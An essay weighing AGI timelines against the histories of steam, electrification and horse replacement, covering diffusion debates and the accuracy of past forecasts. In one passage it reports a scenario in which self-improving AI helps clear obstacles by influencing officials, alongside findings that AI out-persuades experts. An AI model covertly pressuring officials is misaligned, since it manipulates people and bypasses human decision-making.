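Alexander gives the odds for a single advance. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six problems, and each might need its own advance. To see what difference this makes, suppose that each missing idea arrives at a constant rate, with a median wait of nine years.

| What is missing | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 3.7 years | 9 years |
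| Two, which people can look for at the same time | 9 years | 16 years |
| Two, where the search for one can't start until the other arrives | 12.5 years | 22 years |
| Six, which people can look for at the same time | 20 years | 29 years |

Needing a second idea hardly doubles the median, but it greatly reduces the chance of an early arrival, which Alexander's argument depends on. A sceptic therefore does better to argue that several independent things are missing than that one missing thing is very large. The figures for six problems assume that they are independent, which is unlikely. For example, an AI that could keep learning on the job might also become more reliable at it. Watt's condenser likewise dealt with both the wasted heat and the poor vacuum.

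### What the next approach would inherit

Even after someone has the idea, it may take years to make it work, as the transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander says most of that time went into building bigger models, and that companies wouldn't have to wait again because they already have the computers. He expects them to look seriously at new paradigms only when language models stop improving. He then expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it had stopped.

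Watt also had an industry to build on. He could take over the boiler, the beam and the pump rods from Newcomen's engine, and mine owners already knew what an engine was for. He still needed ten years to turn his idea into a satisfactory full-sized engine, mainly because his design needed a tighter piston than anyone could make. A new kind of AI might likewise use existing data centres but be delayed by a part that nobody has had to make well before. How likely that is depends on what is missing, and the best-known sceptics disagree about what that is.

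Marcus argued on stage in 2026 that language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules (Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*). In an earlier reply to Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he had already answered the title question "Probably so." A reader of his newsletter quotes him as saying he would rather see the next trillion dollars go to hybrids of the two than to language models alone. But he thinks AI companies have started to build such hybrids. In a post on X, Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication" and said he had described Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the biggest advance since the language model.

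If that is true, an advance of roughly the size Marcus was asking for has already happened, and it built on everything already in place. He may well think much more is needed, but his diagnosis doesn't suggest a long delay, because symbolic methods are decades old and companies with enormous budgets are now using them.

LeCun wants a bigger change. In a talk, he called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He wants to build world models, which predict the results of actions and so can be used to plan. They would learn from video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text. LeCun accepts that language models are useful, and told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that there is a market for them. But according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said at a Paris conference that they are "completely useless"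 with signals such as video or industrial sensor data.

LeCun has a large stake in being right. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts the first investment in his company, AMI Labs, at a reported $1 billion, and Gamble's firm is one of its backers. That is no reason to reject his argument, but with so much money funding the search, someone who agrees with him about what is missing has less reason to think it will stay missing for long. World models would still be based on deep learning, so they could use existing chips and expert staff, though they would need different data. LeCun wrote on X in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could take much longer.

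### Byrnes and the idea that needs very little

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the next paradigm will need so little that it will inherit almost nothing from earlier work. *Foom and Doom 1* argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method. The instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes, and the cortex repeats much the same small circuit about 100 million times. The same kind of brain invented farming and rockets without evolving specially for either. Byrnes expects somebody to find a method like this in "probably 5 to 25 years".

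He guesses that training such an AI would take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A commenter on his essay estimates that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which at the same price would cost

$200,000 × (2 × 10²²) / (3 × 10²³) ≈ $13,000.

Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. Byrnes expects the method to look unimportant until shortly before it overtakes people, and then to go from clearly relevant to far beyond human ability within two years. Alexander's advice to extrapolate from language models would fail, because the new approach would start far behind them and soon improve much faster.

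Another commenter doubts that it could need so little hardware. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes. A good consumer graphics card holds 32 gigabytes, so storing them all would take more than 3,000 cards. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how much of the brain's wiring an AI would need to copy, but Byrnes's estimate holds only if the amount is very small.

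Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that a proof can be simple and still take a long time to find.

A more sceptical reader asks why anyone should expect this idea soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for generations without finding its basic method, and people now think AGI is close mainly because language models have succeeded, a reason that disappears if those models fail. The commenter who worked out the cost of a brain's lifetime of computing replies that the falling cost is a separate reason. The cost should drop from $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years, so many more people will be able to run experiments at that scale. But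 he doesn't think this alone justifies more than about a 25% chance within ten years.

Byrnes has also made a testable claim about language models. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, which he posted in March 2026, he imagines training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. The model is then given textbooks on the subject and unlimited space for notes. Byrnes predicts that it still could not make progress of its own, because the ideas build on one another and a model with a fixed network has to work them out again, in a limited number of steps, each time it produces a word. A student's brain, by contrast, would slowly change as she studied the same books, until the early chapters seemed obvious.

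A commenter replies that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that it could grasp each idea in fewer steps the next time. Training could reward it for doing this well. He agrees that current models are bad at it, but thinks they may not need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, since they already know so much. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require an expensive new model with a branch of mathematics missing from its training.

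Companies may also find a way round the problem before anyone solves it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an AI that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, to its notes after each. If it can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for the task in hand, the notes will fill the rest in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the company may have released a successor. The notes supply missing facts, but the AI doesn't get more intelligent until the new model arrives.

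Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever consider continual learning a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects it is easier than it looks. Patel still expects AGI within "the next decade or two", according to his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but he did not say what would count as satisfying, so the two sides may still disagree in January 2027 about whether he was right.

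## From a working machine to widespread use

Newcomen's engine drained its first mine in 1712, but water-wheels supplied more of Britain's power than steam did until about 1830. The wait for widespread use therefore includes both finding a missing idea and diffusion, the spread of a working technology through an economy. People who expect AI to change the world slowly usually have diffusion in mind.

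### Why engines took so long to leave the mine

Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, counts more than fifty years from Newcomen's engine to wide use in factories, and about a hundred to steamships and locomotives. Engines had to turn smoothly and burn less coal before factories could use them widely. Even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive, so steam transport wasn't practical until high-pressure engines were developed.

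Most farms never used steam engines, because heavy machinery damages the soil. Coal was also dirty, and people had to shovel it. Refined oil, a cleaner fuel that people could pump, came more than 150 years after Newcomen's engine. Farmers took up tractors only when the internal combustion engine provided more power for less weight.

Most of these causes are faults in the engine. A mill owner in 1730 had no useful steam engine to adopt, because none on sale could turn his machinery well. Crawford's hundred years therefore include decades of invention, and that stage would be shorter for a technology that improves faster.

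Cost figures support this reading. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts puts the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill at £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. As the cost fell between 1830 and 1870, Britain's steam power grew from 160,000 horsepower to about two million.

### How little steam added at first

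Crafts also estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of output per worker. A type of capital contributes roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. From 1760 to 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added

4.3% × 0.001 ≈ 0.004% a year.

Improvements that made each horsepower cheaper added another 0.005%. The figures below include railways from 1830.

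| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, per year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21% |

In its best twenty years, steam raised output per worker by about 8%. In the first forty years the table covers, it added less than half a percent. Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years, and at about a hundred in the version published in the *Economic Journal* (Crafts 2004).

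The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as those factories gained by clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these were small before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Counting them would probably make the late peak stand out more. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam.

By the same kind of accounting, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Many economists at the time thought computers were a disappointment. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people had expected so much.

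### The factories that electric motors needed

Electric motors better show how slowly people adopt a machine that already works. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) noted that in 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Motors took roughly another two decades to reach half.

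In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines. They kept the same building and order of work.

The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories then no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy shafting. They could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

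Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Output relative to labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year in that period, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

Waiting had made sense for many owners because their old factories still worked. Suppose that an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and that an electric one would cost $110,000 a year, with $80,000 for running it and $30,000 for paying off the building. The owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old factory. If it burned down, paying for a similar building would add $25,000 a year, bringing the total to $125,000, and the electric factory would be cheaper. A better technology can therefore spread only as fast as the old equipment wears out, unless the savings are large enough to pay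 for scrapping it.

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to motors. Electricity also became cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce. After 1920, an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. These changes gave employers new reasons to reorganise their factories just as motors made reorganising easier.

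There is also a mathematical reason for the delay. Suppose that electrified factories need a fraction g less labour and capital for the same output, and that a share s of industry has electrified. Productivity then grows at a rate of

g × s′ / (1 − g × s),

where s′ is how fast s is rising. If s follows an S-curve, s′ is greatest at the halfway point, while the bottom of the fraction is still shrinking. The fastest productivity growth therefore comes a little after half of industry has switched.

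David used the comparison to explain why computers had not yet raised American productivity much. He later estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through factories around 1900. Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. This seemed to justify his patience, but growth slowed again in the following decade.

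David did not claim to have predicted the productivity surge. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he warned that close matches between the two technologies' figures were probably coincidences. He used the history to argue that it was too early for disappointment, but said that it could not show whether or when a surge would come.

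### Horses

In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, published a short essay called *Horses*, in which he uses engines to argue that steady progress can have sudden effects. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, which multiplies to

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.

Horses hardly noticed for more than a century. Then, Jones says, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

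Jones's figure for engines holds up well. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, reports that engines turned 0.5% of their fuel's heat into work around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900, a 40-fold gain. If Newcomen's engine of 1712 was about as good as those of 1750, efficiency rose by an average of 22% a decade from 1712 to 1900. But progress was less steady than Jones suggests, at about 38% a decade in the first half of the nineteenth century and 15% in the second.

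His figure exaggerates how quickly horses declined. The Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates, which the Census Bureau reprinted in its *Historical Statistics of the United States*, show a slower decline on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Fall since 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million | – |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 28% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 46% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 71% |
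| 1960 | 3.1 million | 88% |

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* has similar figures, with horses 70% below their peak by 1950 and 85% below it by 1960. The farm estimates fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, and by 79% between 1940 and 1960, the steepest two decades. So most of the horses did disappear within about twenty years, but a fall of nearly 90% took about forty. The table leaves out city horses, many of which had already lost their work to cars and lorries.

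Jones's main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. A farmer replaces a horse when a machine becomes cheaper for the same job, and earlier improvements make no difference to the horse. Suppose that a job costs $100 with a horse and $1,000 with an engine, and that engines get 20% better value each decade. The engine becomes cheaper after

ln(10) / ln(1.2) ≈ 12.6 decades.

For 126 years, steady progress replaces no horses. How fast they go after that depends on how much the jobs differ. If the cost at which farmers switch ranges from $120 for some jobs to $80 for others, the engine passes through the whole range in

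ln(120 / 80) / ln(1.2) ≈ 2.2 decades.

If the range is $200 to $50, it takes 7.6 decades. Faster improvement shortens both times in the same proportion. If the technology doubled in value every year, the wider range would take two years.

The tractors that replaced farm horses used engines that burned petrol or similar fuels, not the steam engines on Jones's curve. A farmer in 1900 could not have used a graph of steam engines' efficiency to predict when a light enough machine would arrive. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules.

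Engines increased the demand for horses before replacing them. Roots of Progress quotes the 1860 agricultural census, which reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and attributed it partly to railways. Trains carried goods between towns, but people still needed horses to deliver them to the door. Similarly, if AI raises the demand for some kinds of worker today, that is only weak evidence that it will still do so when it improves.

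Workers may also turn out to be more like coal miners than horses. DeLong points out that every improvement in steam engines made miners' work more valuable, until oil took over. The same progress hurt those whose work the engines did and helped those who supplied what the engines needed, so we can't tell from an engine's efficiency alone which workers will gain or lose.

### AI as normal technology

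Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Narayanan writes on a slide that these effects will unfold "over decades."

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion piece, separates four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

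Better models speed up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the technology improves very fast. After OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in 2025, people who were disappointed by it came to agree with them. They found this odd, because their view had never depended on AI progress stalling. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against it.

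The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and quoted some of their main evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit another crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer program for detecting sepsis had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so caution was reasonable.

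The AI Futures Project replies that these examples involve an older kind of AI. A hospital has to buy a sepsis program, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that use of AI by legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. People can talk to a language model much as they would to an assistant, so they can use it in their existing work without waiting for management to adopt it. The project therefore expects the speed of adoption to depend on the boldest users rather than the most cautious.

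Those surveys show that doctors and lawyers will try AI without waiting for their institutions, but not how much of their work it does. A lawyer who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email may be counted the same as one who uses AI for every case.

However, the project's case rests mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than on doctors and lawyers. AI companies are skilled users of their own products, and few rules stop them from using a new model at once. The project thinks AI will be improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It accepts that factories and robots will require more work.

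Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. They are right about some of these obstacles. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, whoever designed the drug. But if an application takes two years because officials have thousands of pages to read, a very capable AI could shorten the wait, provided the officials are willing to rely on it.

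Influencing officials would take persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and had nearly three times the effect of professional canvassers in appeals for real donations. This makes the prediction less likely to hold but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests.

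A 2026 post on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that organisations adopt AI slowly but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both could be true, because how long a technology takes to spread is a poor guide to how much it eventually changes.

### Users, work and output

Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, but they were expensive, while a chatbot could be free. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

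Use at work is much smaller. The survey behind the 40% figure also found that people used AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which is what one gets by assuming that AI makes those hours 25% more productive:

3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%.

They offer the estimate as a sign of how limited AI's effect was, but it is large compared with steam's early contribution. Spread over the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, it comes to between 0.07% and 0.5% a year. Even the low figure is several times what steam added before 1830, and the high one is above steam's peak. The comparison is rough because the AI figures come from people's reports of their own work, while the steam figures are estimates from national accounts.

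Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would reach 50% in early 2031. Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

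Measured results lag further behind. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but that software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how such a large gain can shrink. If coding takes a fraction p of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by a factor of

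1 / (1 − p + p / 2.8).

A factor of 1.3 requires p to be about 0.36. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. Another possible explanation is that some of the extra code was worthless. Either way, counting only lines of code would have greatly overestimated the effect.

Average figures can also fail to show large effects on particular people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread job losses, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

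### Which of steam's delays apply to AI

A factory owner who wanted steam power had to buy an engine, which cost about £60 per horsepower in 1830. AI also needs expensive machinery, but a few companies buy it and everyone else rents. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly 2% of American GDP. Investors in the age of steam also spent large sums quickly when they expected a profit. By 1855, twenty-five years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, Britain's railways were worth 30% of a year's GDP.

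AI also reaches its users much more easily than steam engines did, at least for work that people do on a screen. A mine with a Newcomen engine gained nothing from Watt's condenser until somebody rebuilt or replaced the engine. An AI company can give millions of people a new model in a day over existing networks, but warehouse robots still need physical delivery. Easy access doesn't guarantee use, however. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, hardly anyone was choosing them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically.

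AI most resembles earlier technologies in that work has to be redesigned around it. A company that gives each employee an agent but keeps every approval and meeting is doing what factory owners did when they attached motors to their old shafts. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its systems, which suggests that a capable model isn't enough. Still, changing an office procedure doesn't require a new building, and new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start. I expect the redesign to take less than the forty years that factories needed, but nobody has good evidence of how much less.

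Steam engines also helped to improve themselves in a limited way, by draining the mines that produced coal for more engines. But they could not design better engines, and for two centuries efficiency rose by only about 20% a decade. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It later reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That figure came from ratings by the company's own models, so it needs an independent check.

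If AI does speed up its own development, it will mainly shorten delays caused by faults in the machine, the kind that account for most of Crawford's hundred years. It will shorten the reorganisation of work only where the slow part is something AI can do, such as rewriting old software. A better model may not save much time where people are slow because they disagree about who should be in charge or who is to blame when the AI makes a mistake.

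## Choosing and testing an analogy

Steam engines, electric motors and tractors spread at different speeds, so people can find a precedent whether they expect AI to change the world slowly or suddenly. In 2021, two readers of Scott Alexander's blog chose precedents in which people had worried centuries too early. He replied that anyone can win an argument this way by choosing which point in a technology's history to compare with AI.

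### Gunpowder and stone towers

A reader called Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in the year 1400. The engineer has noticed that gunpowder weapons keep getting stronger, so he warns the citizens that such weapons will soon destroy whole cities, and he proposes a Gunpowder Safety Committee. City-destroying weapons did arrive, 545 years later. But the committee could have done nothing about them, since nobody in 1400 knew what uranium or an isotope was. A more sensible colleague tells him to worry about Ottoman cannons and the city walls. (Ottoman cannons breached those walls in 1453.)

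Another reader, Deiseach, imagined a Stone Age builder who has piled up some rocks and has a vision of the Burj Dubai, the skyscraper now called the Burj Khalifa. He thinks he just needs more rocks. In fact he needs steel, algebra and a theory of mechanics, and the chemistry of iron ore seems to have nothing to do with towers.

Alexander answered at Astral Codex Ten that whether we conclude we should worry about AI depends on whether we compare it to cases where people would have been right to worry. If today's AI problems are like fireworks keeping a Byzantine awake, and the long-term ones are like the Ottoman cannons, then the Byzantine should worry about the long term. If today's problems are like the cannons and the long-term ones are like nuclear weapons, he shouldn't. We can't learn from the history of Constantinople which comparison is right.

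This is a good reply to anyone who relies on one hand-picked case. Suppose that only one technology in five moves quickly from a crude start to something important, and that a well-read person knows 30 histories. The chance that at least one of the 30 is a fast one is

1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

and the chance that at least one is slow is even closer to certain. Both sides could therefore produce an example whatever the truth about AI, so the likelihood ratio of a single chosen example is about 1. But someone who reports that 6 of the 30 were fast has told us something. Alexander's reply doesn't touch that kind of argument, provided that the person didn't also hand-pick the 30.

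A single case can also be useful if it comes with a reason that we can check. Deiseach gave one, which was that rock has the wrong material properties. This is only partly true. Ordinary limestone crushes at a pressure of roughly 50 million pascals and weighs about 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, so a straight column of it could reach

50,000,000 / (2,600 × 9.8) ≈ 1,960 metres

before its own weight crushed the bottom. The Burj Khalifa is 828 metres tall. What stone lacks is strength in tension, so a slender stone tower would crack when the wind bent it. A builder who only wanted height could get a long way by piling up rocks, as the Egyptians did, but one who wanted a spire would need steel. A sceptic who uses this comparison ought to say what today's AI lacks that corresponds to strength in tension, and which tasks need it.

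Dionysus also argued that preparing for a danger is useless if you don't understand how it will work. Alexander gave a counterexample in the same post. Programmers in 1970 couldn't have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have predicted that storing only two digits of the year would eventually cause trouble, and changing the habit then would have saved a lot of work in 1999. Later programs inherited that habit, whereas the atomic bomb inherited almost nothing that a gunpowder committee could have regulated. So the value of early work on AI safety depends heavily on whether the dangerous systems will descend from today's.

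### What the two camps disagree about

This exchange settled nothing, which fits Fisher and Severini's view that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree about three questions. One is whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it. Another is how long a period we can sensibly reason about. Kurzweil's curve starts at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

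The third question is whether innovations will keep up with bottlenecks, the problems that hold up progress until someone solves them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, progress becomes runaway. Two people could know the same things about how a language model works and still expect different outcomes.

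That much is convincing, but their larger claim, that the disagreement is mainly about history and not about the technology, needs more evidence than they have. They interpreted some prominent authors they had chosen and arranged them in what they call "stylized contrasts", without surveying anyone or coding a sample of texts. This method can show that assumptions about history matter to these authors, but not how much those assumptions matter compared with technical disagreements.

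Some of the sceptical arguments Fisher and Severini report are in fact technical. Acemoglu, for example, argues that a model trained on human behaviour will mostly copy it, and so won't do better than people. Bergstrom and West's forecast that language models would soon hit fundamental limits was also about the technology. Christiano and Yudkowsky fit Fisher and Severini's account better, since they disagreed deeply about the longer run but struggled to find any near-term event to bet on.

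A survey could test the claim by asking both camps to predict next year's scores on a few benchmarks and the date of AGI. If the predicted scores overlap and the dates are decades apart, Fisher and Severini are right. The surveyors would have to choose respondents carefully. Fisher and Severini complain that about 68% of the respondents in the surveys the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on came from conferences the surveys' own creators had organised.

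### Do analogies predict anything?

There is some experimental evidence that analogies help forecasters who use them in a disciplined way. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. In their method, each expert lists analogous cases, rates how similar each one is to the target conflict, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then works out the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't adjust it.

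| Forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts with no method | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies reduced the error rate by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. Working together didn't help the experts.

The 60% is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned experts at random to have two analogies and relevant experience. Those experts may have known more about conflicts. A forecaster of AGI can't easily join that group in any case, because nobody alive helped to develop Newcomen's steam engine, though some people alive did help to build the internet.

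In related work on the same kind of conflict, experts' confidence did not predict their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. With so few forecasts, a gap this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five, so we shouldn't conclude that confident experts are worse. The article also mentions an earlier study in which Green had people act out the conflicts, which reduced error by 47%. Role-playing may be the better method for forecasting a strike or a takeover, but it can't be used for an invention.

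All of this evidence is about conflicts between people, with a short list of possible decisions and an outcome the researchers already knew. It supports listing several cases and having someone other than the advocate do the arithmetic. It doesn't show whether analogies can predict when a technology will arrive.

### How technology forecasts have fared

For that we need old forecasts that someone has since checked. The largest effort came from Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, who reported to the Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess.

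*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of nine forecast attributes, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy reports that forecasts from numerical trends were more accurate than those from opinion, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Most technology-history analogies about AGI are long-range and non-numerical.

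However, Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests that someone who knows the history of engines can help to judge whether a machine will ever do useful work, but that the date should be estimated with quantitative methods. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so this sample doesn't support the common belief that technology always takes longer than people predict.

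Forecasts about computers have been unusually accurate. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technologies that they expected by 2000. Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that people could already see in 1967. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots, though they couldn't explain it from their data.

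Military forecasts have a respectable record too. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), experts gave predictions from the 1990s about weapons of 2020 an average accuracy score of 0.76.

Luke Muehlhauser, by contrast, argues in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it is hard to learn much of value from this body of work. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and they could seem accurate by making easy predictions, such as that the world would have more than five billion people in ten years.

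Muehlhauser also doubts the comparisons with random guessing used by Fye and her colleagues and by Mullins (2018). The latter, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, is a follow-up he commissioned, which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. If a question has three possible answers, a guesser will be right a third of the time. But a guesser's chance of being right about "optical computers by 1995" depends on what else the guesser might have said, and there is no natural list of alternatives.

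We can't judge the forecasters' skill from a figure like 76% or 80%. Comparisons within one study are more useful, because the same people scored all the forecasts by the same rules. Even these comparisons have a weakness, since forecasters may choose to use trends on the questions where trends are reliable.

### The record of forecasts about AI

Sceptics often dismiss current predictions of AGI by pointing to earlier ones that failed. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original predictions and found that their record was bad, but not as bad as people say.

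Evans cites Minsky's forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence in "three to eight years", which comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

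There was also plenty of real optimism. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed the date by sixteen years, to about 1994.

A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture of opinion than quotations do. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong, and by most definitions the second was too. But the largest group gave the most cautious answer, even though the survey came at the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype.

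He also thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, rather than human-level AI. He knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. If he is right, only about one earlier wave of excitement about AGI has failed, so the reference class is too small to give much of a base rate.

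We can't learn much from the pattern of individual forecasts either, because about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

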